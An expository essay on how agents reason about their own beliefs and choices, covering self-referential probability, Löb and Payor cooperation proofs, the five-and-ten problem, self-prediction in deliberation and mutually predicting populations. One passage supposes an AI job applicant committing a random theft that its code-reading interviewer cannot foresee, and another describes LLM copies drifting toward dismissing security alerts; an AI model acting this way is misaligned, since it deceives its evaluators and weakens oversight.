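A logical inductor also learns to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own current probabilities. If its probabilities for a series of sentences lie within some range by a clear margin, it becomes almost certain that they do, and the margin needed shrinks towards zero. This property is close to the reflection principle of 2013, but a program can compute probabilities that satisfy it. The inductor also learns to rely on its later probabilities. Its probability for x, conditional on giving x more than 80% on a certain later day, comes to be about 80% or more,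 provided the condition is slightly blurred around the threshold.

All these guarantees hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the errors take to become small, and the known algorithm is far too slow to run in practice. They are therefore of little use to a pollster with one election to forecast, but they show that a computable reasoner can handle such sentences without contradiction.

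### What an agent can give up

The imprecision in these results is necessary. In *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) prove that the exact rule "given that my probability for x is a, the probability of x is a" contradicts the laws of probability once sentences can refer to themselves. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen regarded this rule, under which an agent takes her own probabilities at face value, as uncontroversial.

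The proof uses the sentence "I am not certain of this sentence", where being certain means giving probability 1. Suppose the agent gives some chance to being certain of it. By the rule, the sentence has probability 1 given that she is certain of it. But if she is certain of it, the sentence is false, so she must give probability 0 to being certain of it. She therefore gives probability 1 to not being certain of it, which is what the sentence states, so she is certain of it. Having proved this, she must give probability 1 to being certain of it, which contradicts the earlier probability of 0.

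A similar problem affects trust in one's future beliefs. Suppose an agent treats her probabilities at some later date in the same way, and won't in fact change her mind before then. Cieśliński and colleagues show that she can't be certain that she won't. They also prove that several natural principles of introspection, such as "if I am certain of x, I am certain that I am certain of x", can't be added as axioms to the laws of probability.

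Without any such principle, the laws of probability are consistent, even for sentences about probability. Cieśliński and colleagues prove this with a model in which every probability is 0 or 1. An agent with such probabilities might give the probabilistic liar a probability of 0. She is then certain that it is false, but giving it 0 makes it true, so she is wrong about her own beliefs even though they obey the laws of probability.

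Campbell-Moore instead lets an agent have a range of probabilities for a paradoxical sentence, perhaps the whole range from 0 to 1, rather than a single number. Her construction adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which neither "this sentence is not true" nor its negation counts as true. She then uses the word "true" to state introspection: if it is true that the agent gives x a probability of at least a, the agent is certain that she does. This version is consistent, because "true" doesn't apply in the paradoxical cases. In one variant in Campbell-Moore's thesis *Self-referential probability* (2016), even a sentence of the form "x or not x" can fail to have probability 1.

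The thesis also discusses Caie's proposal that an agent should judge her degrees of belief by how accurate they would be if she held them. Suppose she wants the smallest total squared error on the probabilistic liar and its negation. Giving the liar 50% makes it false, with an error of 0.25. The best figure for its negation is then 100%, with no error. But these add up to 150%, which breaks the laws of probability. The best she can do within those laws is 50% for each, with a total error of 0.5. Campbell-Moore concludes that we should keep the laws and reject the proposal. She suggests that an agent should instead use the beliefs she already has to judge how accurate a set of beliefs is.

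*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* returns to agents whose beliefs are all-or-nothing. Its two logics allow beliefs to combine freely, but they drop the rule that an agent who believes x also believes that she believes x, which is the counterpart of line 5 in Löb's proof. In its place, the stricter logic requires that the agent believe x only if she doesn't also believe that she fails to know x. Requiring her to believe that she knows x would bring back the dropped rule, and Löb's theorem with it.

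This protects belief but not knowledge. Both logics keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that she knows whatever the logic proves. Cieśliński and colleagues note, in discussing truth, that a pair of principles like this leads to a contradiction called the Kaplan–Montague paradox. The sentence "I do not know this sentence" produces it. If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, so she wouldn't know it. Therefore she doesn't know it, but this proves the sentence, so by the rule she does know it.

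### Payor's lemma

Some of the lost cooperation can be recovered by replacing Löb's theorem with a lemma due to James Payor: if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, by Andrew Critch, makes this replacement.

Let x mean "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads □x → x as a statement that the group is trustworthy, because if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma assumes that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy in this sense. For provability, the six-line proof uses the first two derivability conditions but not the third, and it needs no specially constructed sentence like Löb's ψ.

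| Line | Sentence | Reason if □ means "provable" | Reason if □ means "has probability above c" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Logic | Logic |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Line 1 and conditions 1 and 2 | Line 1, since x can't be more probable than what it implies |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | The lemma's assumption | The lemma's assumption |
| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Line 4 and condition 1 | Line 4, since theorems have probability 1 |
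| 6 | x | Lines 3 and 5 | Lines 3 and 5 |

When □ means provability, Payor's lemma mainly simplifies the proof of cooperation. Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x, so the lemma and the theorem set the same condition for cooperation, but the lemma requires less nested reasoning. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* represents each level of one player imagining another as a possible world, and finds that the proof goes two worlds deep with Payor's approach and four with Löb's.

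The last column of the table gives the probabilistic version, which *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* credits to Abram Demski. At line 2, the proof moves from one uncertain belief to a weaker claim that logically follows from it, so the claim is at least as probable as the belief. The proof never combines two uncertain beliefs. An agent with a 90% threshold can therefore use the lemma even though it can't use Löb's theorem.

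Demski's proof assumes only that the agent can prove two laws about its own probabilities: that theorems have probability 1, and that a sentence is at least as probable as anything that provably implies it. These laws are consistent, but only trivially, because an agent could satisfy both by giving every sentence probability 1. To rule this out, Demski suggests adding a law that refutable sentences have probability 0. For a full theory of probability, he also suggests adding that P(x) + P(y) equals P(x and y) + P(x or y). He did not prove that the four laws are consistent together, and self-reference could make them inconsistent.

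*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* tried to fill the gap with the 2013 logic. Its argument treats "has probability 1" and "is provable" as interchangeable, and a commenter objected with the sentence "My probability for this sentence is below 1". In the 2013 logic, an agent that gave this sentence a probability below 1 would be certain that it had done so, so it would be certain that the sentence was true. The agent must therefore give it probability 1, which makes the sentence false, and no sound system could prove it. The post's author later added a note that its framing was somewhat confused.

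Cieśliński and colleagues answered Demski's question by proving that a set of axioms implying all four laws is consistent. However, every probability in their model is 0 or 1, so the proof doesn't describe a sensible agent with degrees of belief in between.

Members of a group can now cooperate without proofs of one another's behaviour. Each follows the rule "cooperate if you are more than 90% confident that, if we all believed we would all cooperate, we would". If every member can verify from the others' code that they follow this rule, the lemma applies and everyone cooperates. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* likens this to an assurance contract, in which each donor promises to pay only if enough others sign. Members may have different thresholds, as long as "believed" in the rule means believing with enough confidence to meet the highest threshold.

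The members don't have to be fully reliable. Suppose three agents each have more than a 90% chance of cooperating once their condition holds. The chance that at least one fails is then below 30%, so all three cooperate with a probability above 70%. But the agents' conclusion is weaker in this case. They can prove that they assign joint cooperation a probability above 70%, which is a guide to what they will do only if their probabilities are accurate.

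The lemma also depends on the designers having already decided what counts as cooperating. *Comparing Payor & Löb* looks for a general procedure that would let an agent choose among arbitrary actions in the same way. Löb's theorem suggests that an agent using proofs could search for the action with the best provable consequences and take it, but the article finds no counterpart for probabilities yet.

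## Predicting a choice while making it

A central bank governor who wants to forecast unemployment before deciding whether to raise interest rates seems to need to predict her own decision first. A colleague could predict it from her past votes, but several philosophers argue that the governor herself should not predict it while she is still deciding.

A person can form a view of what she will do by predicting it or by deciding it, but the grounds are different. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), neuroscientists implant a chip that lets them control a volunteer's thoughts and behaviour, and tell him they plan to send him for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them and predicts he will go walking, although he hasn't decided to. Someone who decides to take a walk reaches the same view of her future from her reasons for walking, not from evidence about how likely she is to do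 it.

### Betting on oneself

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi argues that someone choosing between options should not assign a probability to any of them. Wolfgang Spohn had argued much the same in 1977. The thesis applies only to the choice she is making now, and other people may still predict what she will choose. Levi also holds a weaker thesis, that she must regard each of her options as a real possibility.

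In the main argument, a person's probability for an event is the price she would think fair for a bet that pays $1 if it happens. Spohn argued that bets on one's own acts don't work like this. Suppose a diner slightly prefers white wine to red, but would order red for a profit of more than $4. A friend offers her a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if she orders red. She takes it, orders red and makes $5. If the bet cost $4 and paid $6, the profit would be only $2, and she would refuse. In both cases the price is two thirds of the prize, so if she were relying on a fixed probability, she would accept both bets or neither. The figures come from *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) by Rabinowicz, who objects that the argument assumes the diner is certain she would order red after taking the first bet.

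Levi's version lets her choose the bet and the wine together. Suppose she prefers red, and the bet pays $10 if she orders it. She could pay up to $10 for the bet without losing anything, because she can order red and get the money back, so her fair price is the full $10. If fair prices measure probabilities, she is certain that she will order red. But then white is no longer a real possibility for her, so by the weaker thesis it isn't one of her options, and the rules of rational choice have nothing left to rule out. Levi concludes that she shouldn't assign probabilities to her options. He allows that she could do so without contradiction if she never used the probabilities to value a bet or an action, but he thinks they would then be useless.

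Rabinowicz accepts that the diner has no fair betting price for her own order, but holds that she can still have a probability for it. The offer of a bet changes how likely she is to order red, so it can't reveal how likely she was before. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives a similar case. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would probably lie awake worrying.

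Rabinowicz also describes a bet that needn't affect the diner's motives. A ticket pays $200 if she orders red. She agrees to either buy or sell it for $90, and the other party decides which. If she gives red a 45% chance, the ticket is worth exactly $90 to her and she doesn't mind whether she buys or sells. If she gives red a 50% chance, the ticket is worth $100 to her, and she risks having to sell it for $10 less than that. A cautious person would therefore agree only if the price matched her probability. The method requires her to have no idea which side she will get, and Rabinowicz admits that this is rare.

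Spohn also had a simpler argument: people choose the option they like most, however probable it is, so the probability serves no purpose. Rabinowicz replies that it can help a person decide what to think about, since she needn't spend much time on an option that looks unattractive and that she will almost certainly reject. Hájek points to theories in which deliberation largely consists of revising such probabilities. Brian Skyrms's version is much like repeatedly correcting a forecast. A person starts undecided, raises the probability of each option that looks better than the average of her options weighted by their current probabilities, recalculates, and continues until the probabilities stop changing.

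For a forecaster with influence, Hájek's most important objection is that a ban on assigning probabilities to one's own choices also rules out overall forecasts of anything that depends on them. He imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he gives to her worrying is then also his probability of going to Iraq. Similarly, suppose the governor gives a recession a 40% chance if she raises rates and a 10% chance if she doesn't. If she also gives it a 25% chance overall, she is committed to a 50% chance of raising rates, because 25% is halfway between 10% and 40%. If she may not assign a probability to raising rates, she may not give an overall probability of recession either.

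### What the two sides agree on

The decision theorist James Joyce rejects the thesis because he thinks people need beliefs about their own decisions to act deliberately. Such beliefs are self-fulfilling. If the governor becomes sure that she has decided to raise rates, her certainty helps make it true, so she doesn't need evidence for it in advance. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that Joyce's view is closer to Spohn's and Levi's than it looks. Joyce accepts that someone deliberating may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, and he rejects reasoning of the form "I will probably do this, so I should". If the governor is leaning towards raising rates, Joyce calls this a partial belief that she will raise them, while Frank Ramsey would have called it a partly formed intention.

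Liu and Price trace the agreement to a familiar fact about self-knowledge. Someone who wants to know whether she believes it is raining looks at the weather, not at her own mind. Similarly, the governor answers the question "Will I raise rates?" by considering whether to raise them. She could carry a phone assistant that predicted her decisions from her past behaviour, and one could choose to count its predictions as hers. Liu and Price use an example like this to show that the thesis is true of some models of an agent and false of others.

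The governor can make her forecast without settling the dispute. Ramsey held that a person can have a degree of belief in q given p without having one in p, and Rabinowicz shows that a theory of choice can use conditional probabilities alone. She can therefore compare her conditional probabilities of 40% and 10% without the 25%.

### Five dollars or ten

Conditional forecasts can also go wrong if the agent knows too much about itself. Textbooks define the probability of B given A as the probability of both divided by the probability of A. For an option the agent is certain not to take, this gives zero divided by zero. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a worse failure, in which the agent gets a definite but absurd answer.

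A program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and is designed to get as much money as possible. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with. The code of its environment sets U equal to A. The program has access to this code and its own, and spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". If it finds a proof of one in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

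The agent takes $5 if the search is long enough, even though it looks certain to take $10. Let S be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof. The program finds it, compares 5 with 0, and takes $5.
2. Then U is 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The program doesn't take $10. An "if" sentence with a false condition is true, so the second half of S is true as well.
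4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. This follows from the code, so the proof system can prove □S → S.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S. The program finds the proof and takes $5.

The system also proves that if the program takes $10, it gets $10. The two results are consistent, and together they imply only that the program doesn't take $10. The proof of S is spurious, like the one that makes a program defect against every opponent. Further reasoning can't correct the mistake, because the proof is valid. Experience can't correct it either, because the program never takes the $10 and so never observes the result.

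Agents that use probabilities can fail in a similar way. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent guided by a logical inductor, whose probabilities behave like market prices. A trader can bet that an action would turn out badly. If the agent then avoids the action, nothing tests the bet, so the trader loses no money and can make the same bet in the next round.

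### Searching in a better order

Step 5 depends on how the program treats what it finds. The program could instead look for any proof about the payoffs of both options, trying short proofs first, and take the option that looks better. In the simple world above, it would soon prove that $5 yields 5 and $10 yields 10, and take $10.

The drawback is that the agent's choice then depends on which facts happen to be easy to prove. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (UDT, or updateless decision theory, recommends the choice the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance) describes a world that runs a long, complicated calculation before paying out the larger sum. The proof that would lead the agent to the larger sum has to follow this calculation, so it becomes longer. The spurious proof is about a choice the agent doesn't make, so it can ignore the calculation and stays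 about the same length. The article also describes an agent that checks proofs supplied by another program. That program can make the agent take the smaller sum by choosing which valid proof to supply, without giving it a false statement.

Proof length isn't a reliable guide to what an action would do, either. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two options. The first yields 10 if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the second yields 5. The agent takes the first option only if PA proves that doing so yields 10. If PA proved this, it could also prove that the agent takes the option and receives 10, and hence that PA is consistent. But PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves that if the agent takes the first option, the payoff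 is 0. Yet PA is consistent, so by any ordinary standard the first option would have yielded 10.

### Leaving every option open

Another repair makes it impossible for the agent to prove that it will reject an option. The agent first searches for a proof that it won't take a given option, and takes that option if it finds one. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe". S and the world's code together imply that the program won't take $10, so a proof of S would now lead it to take $10, which would make S false. Step 4 no longer works, and if the proof system is sound, S has no proof. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed that, for a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, only this rule guarantees the best choice.

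The chicken rule limits what an agent can know about itself. Without it, the navigation app could use the limit of 500 cars an hour in its code to rule out a jam. Under the rule, if sending 600 were among its options, a proof that it wouldn't send 600 would make it send them. The rule is also dangerous if the proof system is unsound, since a false proof that the agent will avoid a disastrous action would make the agent take that action.

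The counterpart for agents that learn from experience is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each option at random with some small probability. If the program took the $5 bill at random in 1% of its choices, it would lose 5 cents per choice on average, but it would learn what both bills are worth. The agent mustn't be able to foresee when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing about the others.

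An agent that is uncertain about its own actions can still misjudge the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It gives going right a positive probability but expects it to end badly because its circuits would be damaged, so it keeps going left for no good reason.

Deliberate exploration has a subtler problem, because a surprise action may have different effects from the same action taken as a policy. In another of their examples, an applicant for a security guard job might get away with one random theft, because an interviewer who can read its code can't foresee the theft or may dismiss it as an anomaly. If stealing were its normal behaviour, the interviewer would see that and not hire it. Similarly, a central bank that raised rates at random once in every hundred meetings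 would learn how markets respond to a surprise rise, but they may respond differently to a rise they expect.

### Forecasting each option separately

The governor forecast the outcome of each option and left her choice out of the forecast. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes a version of this method for programs. For each option, the agent considers a copy of itself, altered to take that option immediately when this decision comes up, and works out how the copy would fare. The copy altered to take $10 does take it, so the condition "if it takes $10" is true of that copy, and a sound system can't prove that the copy ends up with nothing.

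This repair requires the agent to know which part of the world is itself. Demski and Garrabrant remark that the five-and-ten problem looks easy from outside because whoever describes it has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of the work of solving it. The method can also mislead an agent that others can predict. Suppose the agent is playing the prisoner's dilemma against FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. If the agent imagines an altered copy of itself defecting while FairBot still reads the original code, the agent may expect to get 3 points by exploiting FairBot. But if this reasoning led the agent to defect, FairBot would find no proof of cooperation and would defect too. The same problem arises with agents that reason alike, because imagining a change to one copy leaves the others unchanged.

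When nobody bases a decision on predicting the agent, separate forecasts are the least demanding of these repairs. They don't require the agent to act randomly by mistake or threaten to defy its own proofs.

### Whether to publish a warning

Suppose a storm may interrupt petrol deliveries, and an energy agency must decide whether to publish a warning with the probability of a shortage. If it publishes nothing, the chance of a shortage is 30%. A warning would persuade some drivers to postpone journeys, but the higher the published figure, the more drivers would rush to fill their tanks. If the agency publishes p, the chance becomes f(p) = 0.1 + 0.6p, so the correct figure to publish is 25%, because the chance of a shortage would then be 25%.

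| Action | Chance of a shortage |
|---|---|
| Publish the correct figure | 25% |
| Publish nothing | 30% |

If the agency wanted a single forecast before deciding, it would first have to predict its own decision. If it gave itself a 50% chance of publishing, the overall chance would be 27.5%, and that figure would change whenever publishing became more or less likely. Neither row of the table depends on the chance that the agency will publish. The agency can therefore complete both rows, see that publishing is better, and adopt 25% as its forecast once it has decided to publish.

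The table may still include predictions of what the agency will do later. For example, it may have to decide next week whether to release emergency reserves. Even Levi would let it assign a probability to that choice now, because it isn't making the choice yet. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also argues against a blanket ban on using self-predictions in deliberation, though it holds that what a fully rational and strong-willed person would do still matters independently. An agency that expects to mishandle the reserves should account for this in its forecast, but it shouldn't let the expected failure settle what it ought to do next week.

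To use the table, the agency still needs to know how drivers will react. If the effect of the published figure were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the correct figure would be 50% and the agency would do better to publish nothing. It has to learn the size of this effect from earlier warnings or a model of drivers, not by thinking harder about its own decision.

The second row also assumes that drivers infer nothing from the agency's silence. Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to show what can happen when silence is informative. Alice draws a high or a low card, with equal chances, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who is rewarded for accuracy, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she would like to show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is high, and she will lose $1 on each high card,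 or 50 cents a game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% every time and she loses only 25 cents a game.

The agency can apply the same idea to policies, such as publishing every figure or only those below 20%. It still doesn't need to assign a probability to its own choice. But the outcome of each policy now depends on what drivers infer from a warning or from silence, and therefore on how well they can predict the agency.

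## Populations in which many agents predict one another

Drivers who hear a warning of a petrol shortage also make forecasts. Each tries to guess how many others will rush to fill their tanks, while the others do the same. The reaction function f then depends on what people expect of one another, and the chain of predictions about predictions seems to go on forever.

Farmers in a wheat market face this problem if nobody publishes a forecast. As in the earlier example, the price is 12 − 0.5e when all farmers expect a price of e. A farmer can end the regress by stopping after a fixed number of reasoning steps. At level 0, she ignores the other farmers' reasoning and expects last year's price of 10. At level 1, she assumes everyone else is at level 0, so she expects 7. At level 2, she assumes everyone else is at level 1, so she expects 8.5.

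| Farmers' reasoning | Price they expect | Price if all farmers reason this way |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Level 1 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Level 2 | 8.5 | 7.75 |
| Equilibrium | 8 | 8 |

Each level corrects the forecast once more. Since L is 0.5 here, each correction halves the distance to the fixed point at 8. Alternatively, the farmer can solve for the fixed point and expect 8 straight away. This equilibrium forecast is correct if everyone holds it.

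Both methods depend on an assumption about other people. A level-2 farmer is right only if the others are at level 1. If the others are all at level 0, the price is 7, and a farmer who expects the equilibrium price is wrong by 1.

### What a self-model adds

A level-2 agent needs a self-model because it has to represent what others expect it to do. *Absorbing phase transition in a queueing model of coupled adaptive agents* (Vazquez, 2026) simulates two agents that repeatedly choose between a joint activity and their own private tasks. The joint activity takes place only if both choose it, and is then worth R to each. The values of the private tasks vary randomly between 0 and 1. An agent that chooses the joint activity alone gets the value of its best private task minus a penalty c.

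Suppose an agent expects its partner to take part with probability p. It does best to take part whenever its best private task is worth less than R − c(1 − p)/p. With two private tasks, the chance that both are worth less than this is

f(p) = (R − c(1 − p)/p)²,

or zero if the expression in brackets is negative. Let R be 0.94 and c be 0.35. If each agent is certain that the other will take part, each takes part 88% of the time. Expecting 88%, they take part 80% of the time, and the figure then falls to 73%, 65%, 57%, 45%, 27% and finally zero. Zero is the only fixed point at these values.

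Level-0 agents in this model ignore their partner's behaviour. Level-1 agents estimate p from the partner's past choices. Level-2 agents also estimate what the partner expects of them, and work out how taking part would raise that expectation and make the partner more willing to take part too. In simulations with R at 0.94, two level-1 agents spent none of their time in the cooperative state, while a level-1 agent and a level-2 agent spent 94% of their time there.

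The level-1 agents correctly forecast that the partner won't take part. The level-2 agent does better by changing what its partner has to predict. If it always takes part, the partner eventually learns to expect this and takes part 88% of the time.

Reviving cooperation can require patience. In another set of simulations, 45 of 140 level-1 pairs stopped cooperating, and none recovered on its own. Vazquez moved one agent in each of these pairs up to level 2 halfway through, which revived 36% of them. Moving both agents up did no better. Every pair recovered when one agent was prepared to make 1,000 unanswered offers and gave enough weight to later rewards. The agents who persisted earned slightly less than their partners because of their unanswered offers.

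### Two simulated populations

Looking ahead is less useful when many agents do it at once. In *Collective Motion of Predictive Swarms*, Rupprecht and Vural (2016) simulated 5,000 agents that moved around a square at the same speed, consuming a resource that slowly spread out. Simple agents moved in the direction in which the resource increased most steeply. Predictive agents also considered where the resource would be over the next period τ, allowing for what the others would consume. When τ was 0.1, they looked ahead by the time they would need to cross a tenth of the square.

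The predictive agents began by assuming that everyone would behave like a simple agent. They calculated how the resource would change, recalculated everyone's path, and repeated the process. The paths never settled completely. The further ahead the agents looked, the more their paths changed between rounds of calculation, and the less they consumed. They often switched back and forth between the same rich areas, each time finding them crowded with other predictors.

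Prediction did help when few agents used it. In mixed populations of 5,000 agents, predictors with τ at 0.1 consumed more per head than simple agents as long as there were fewer than about 1,650 predictors. With τ at 0.03, the limit was about 1,850. The simulation doesn't rule out a consistent set of paths, because repeated correction can miss a fixed point that exists, as it does with f(p) = 1 − p.

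An outside forecaster can solve for the fixed point directly if she can measure how members of the population respond to one another. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, tried this with groups of 12 copies of a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The copies met in random pairs and chose whether to dismiss a security alert or pass it on for review. Their instructions rewarded them for matching their partner's choice, and each remembered its last five meetings. The researchers wanted to predict how often the remaining copies would dismiss the alert after some were replaced with agents that always dismissed it.

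They first ran groups without such agents and recorded g(d), the average probability that a copy dismissed the alert when it remembered d dismissals by its partners. Suppose k of the 12 agents always dismiss the alert and the rest do so with probability m. A randomly chosen partner then dismisses it with probability

φ = ((12 − k)m + k) / 12.

Treating the five memories as independent gives a probability for each value of d from 0 to 5. Averaging g(d) over these probabilities gives the copies' response, F(m). The forecast is the value of m at which F(m) = m.

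| Agents that always dismiss | Forecast for the other copies | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

Magistrali and Shani recorded these forecasts before the runs. The errors are all below one percentage point, but the measured rates vary so little that a constant guess of 65% would also have passed the researchers' test, which allowed an error of five points. The method also passed in groups of up to 48, although its forecasts tended to be slightly too high. The estimated influence strength of F is at most 0.904, which would guarantee a single fixed point, but the margin of error includes values above 1.

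The measurements had to come from interacting groups, because when the researchers instead tested a single copy with invented memories, the resulting forecast was 18 points too high even for a group with no fixed agents. The copies never saw any of the forecasts, so the experiment doesn't test a forecaster who influences the group.

### Learning to predict one another

Agents inside a population could also learn to predict one another from experience. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a condition under which this works. In their setting, players repeat a game indefinitely and see every move. Each player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might be using. After each round, the player updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the best move given the updated probabilities.

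Kalai and Lehrer's "grain of truth" condition is that each player's prior gives positive weight, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Suppose a player assigns a 1% probability to her opponent's true strategy, which fixes every move, and 99% to the theory that he chooses each move by tossing a coin. Each round that fits the true strategy doubles its odds against the coin theory. After ten rounds, she gives the true strategy a probability of 91%.

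If the prior gives the truth a weight of w, it gives any sequence of moves at least w times its true probability. This limits the player's total prediction error over the whole game to −log w, on a standard logarithmic measure. Because the total is finite, the errors must eventually approach zero. The result holds even if the opponent's behaviour changes over time, so the opponent can be learning too.

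Kalai and Lehrer proved that play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. For any ε > 0, there is a round after which, with probability above 1 − ε, play is within ε of an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching alone.

It is hard to find priors that satisfy the condition for all players at once. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player thinks the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or alternates. The best response is to watch for a few rounds, work out which of these the opponent is doing, and exploit it. But this strategy is on neither player's list. If both add it, the best response changes and may again be missing. The set of strategies has to be a fixed point, meaning that it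 already contains the best responses to itself (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*).

John Nachbar showed in 1997 that this problem affects many repeated games. If each player can learn to predict a varied enough set of strategies, and the two sets are similarly varied, at least one player's best response is a strategy that the other can't learn to predict. Dean Foster and Peyton Young reached a stronger conclusion in 2001. They showed that in some games where players are unsure of each other's payoffs, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other, whatever learning rule they use. When a player acts on a prediction, her opponent sees the move and may change what he does next.

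### Agents included in their own priors

The same problem arises for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, published in 2000. AIXI's prior gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could produce. AIXI itself is not computable, so its prior leaves out any environment that contains another AIXI.

In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved the problem of giving an agent a prior that includes other agents like itself. They used reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Their version of AIXI has access to such an oracle, and its prior covers every environment that a program with this access could produce. Since the agent is one of these programs, those environments include worlds with other agents like it. In 2025, Cole Wyeth and colleagues extended the solution to Self-AIXI, an agent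 that also learns to predict its own actions.

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two in what they call an embedded Bayesian agent. Each of its hypotheses is a "universe", which gives probabilities for both the agent's actions and its observations. In each round, the agent

1. forecasts what it would observe if it took each available action;
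2. takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward;
3. updates the probabilities of the universes on both the action and the observation that follows.

An agent that treats its own actions as evidence can use those actions to learn about other agents. If it cooperates, it gives more weight to universes in which agents like itself cooperate, and so expects more cooperation from them.

For this agent, a grain of truth means giving positive weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself. That universe depends on the agent's prior, because the prior affects how the agent acts. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the condition holds, the agent's forecasts of its own actions and observations converge to the true probabilities. When several agents satisfy it, they come to predict one another correctly without reasoning level by level. Such reasoning adds computation but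 no new information, so it can help only an agent whose forecasts are imperfect.

The agent also needs a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that its forecast gives every possible action a nonzero probability. Otherwise, forecasts about a rejected option would be undefined because they would require dividing by zero.

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles and a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, to show that suitable priors exist. The inductor is a predictor that combines the forecasts of all programs of a certain kind, including programs that query the inductor itself. They prove that at least one such predictor exists for each suitable prior, but don't know whether it is unique. All agents that use it must share a prior, and each can query it only a limited number of times per action, so agents can plan only a finite number of steps ahead, though this number can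 grow over time. Reflective oracles allow different priors and unlimited planning, but they assign the probability of programs that never finish to arbitrary outputs.

No program can run these ideal agents exactly. Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approximate some reflective oracles through a series of guesses that eventually settle, but the program may never be able to tell that they have settled. A neural network trained on the behaviour of interacting agents also produces a forecast without an endless regress, but the forecast is not guaranteed to be consistent with how the agents will respond to it.

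### The copies' dilemma

Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. Let s be the probability that the other copy cooperates given that this one does, and t the probability that it cooperates given that this one defects. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2s. Defecting has an expected payoff of 3t + (1 − t), or 1 + 2t. By this calculation, cooperation is better if s − t is more than one half.

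If the agent knows the other is an exact copy, s is 1 and t is 0, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. If it thinks the other's choice is independent of its own, s equals t and it defects.

Meulemans and colleagues also consider copies who don't know they are copies. They play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being identical, and assumes that otherwise the other's strategy is an independent draw from the same prior. Here s − t equals the agent's current probability that the other is identical, so both defect until this probability passes one half.

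Let mₖ be the prior probability that a randomly drawn strategy defects for the first k rounds if its opponent does too. After k rounds of mutual defection, each agent's probability that the other is identical is

α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ).

With α at 10%, and mₖ halving in each of the first four rounds, the probability rises as follows.

| Rounds of mutual defection | Probability that the other is identical |
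|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 64% |

Both agents cooperate from the fifth round onwards. They wouldn't start cooperating if strategies that always defect had too much weight in the prior. If a random strategy had a 25% chance of defecting forever, for example, α would have to be above 20%.

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who assumes the other's strategy is fixed would gain by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own conditional forecasts and correctly forecasts what actually happens. An embedded equilibrium also requires the agents to agree on how their strategies are related, and therefore on what a change in one agent's behaviour would indicate about the others. Mutual cooperation between copies of the same agent satisfies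 both definitions.

Embedded agents in repeated games provably come to play approximately a subjective embedded equilibrium if they satisfy both "grain" conditions. If they also share the same prior over universes, their play approaches an embedded equilibrium.

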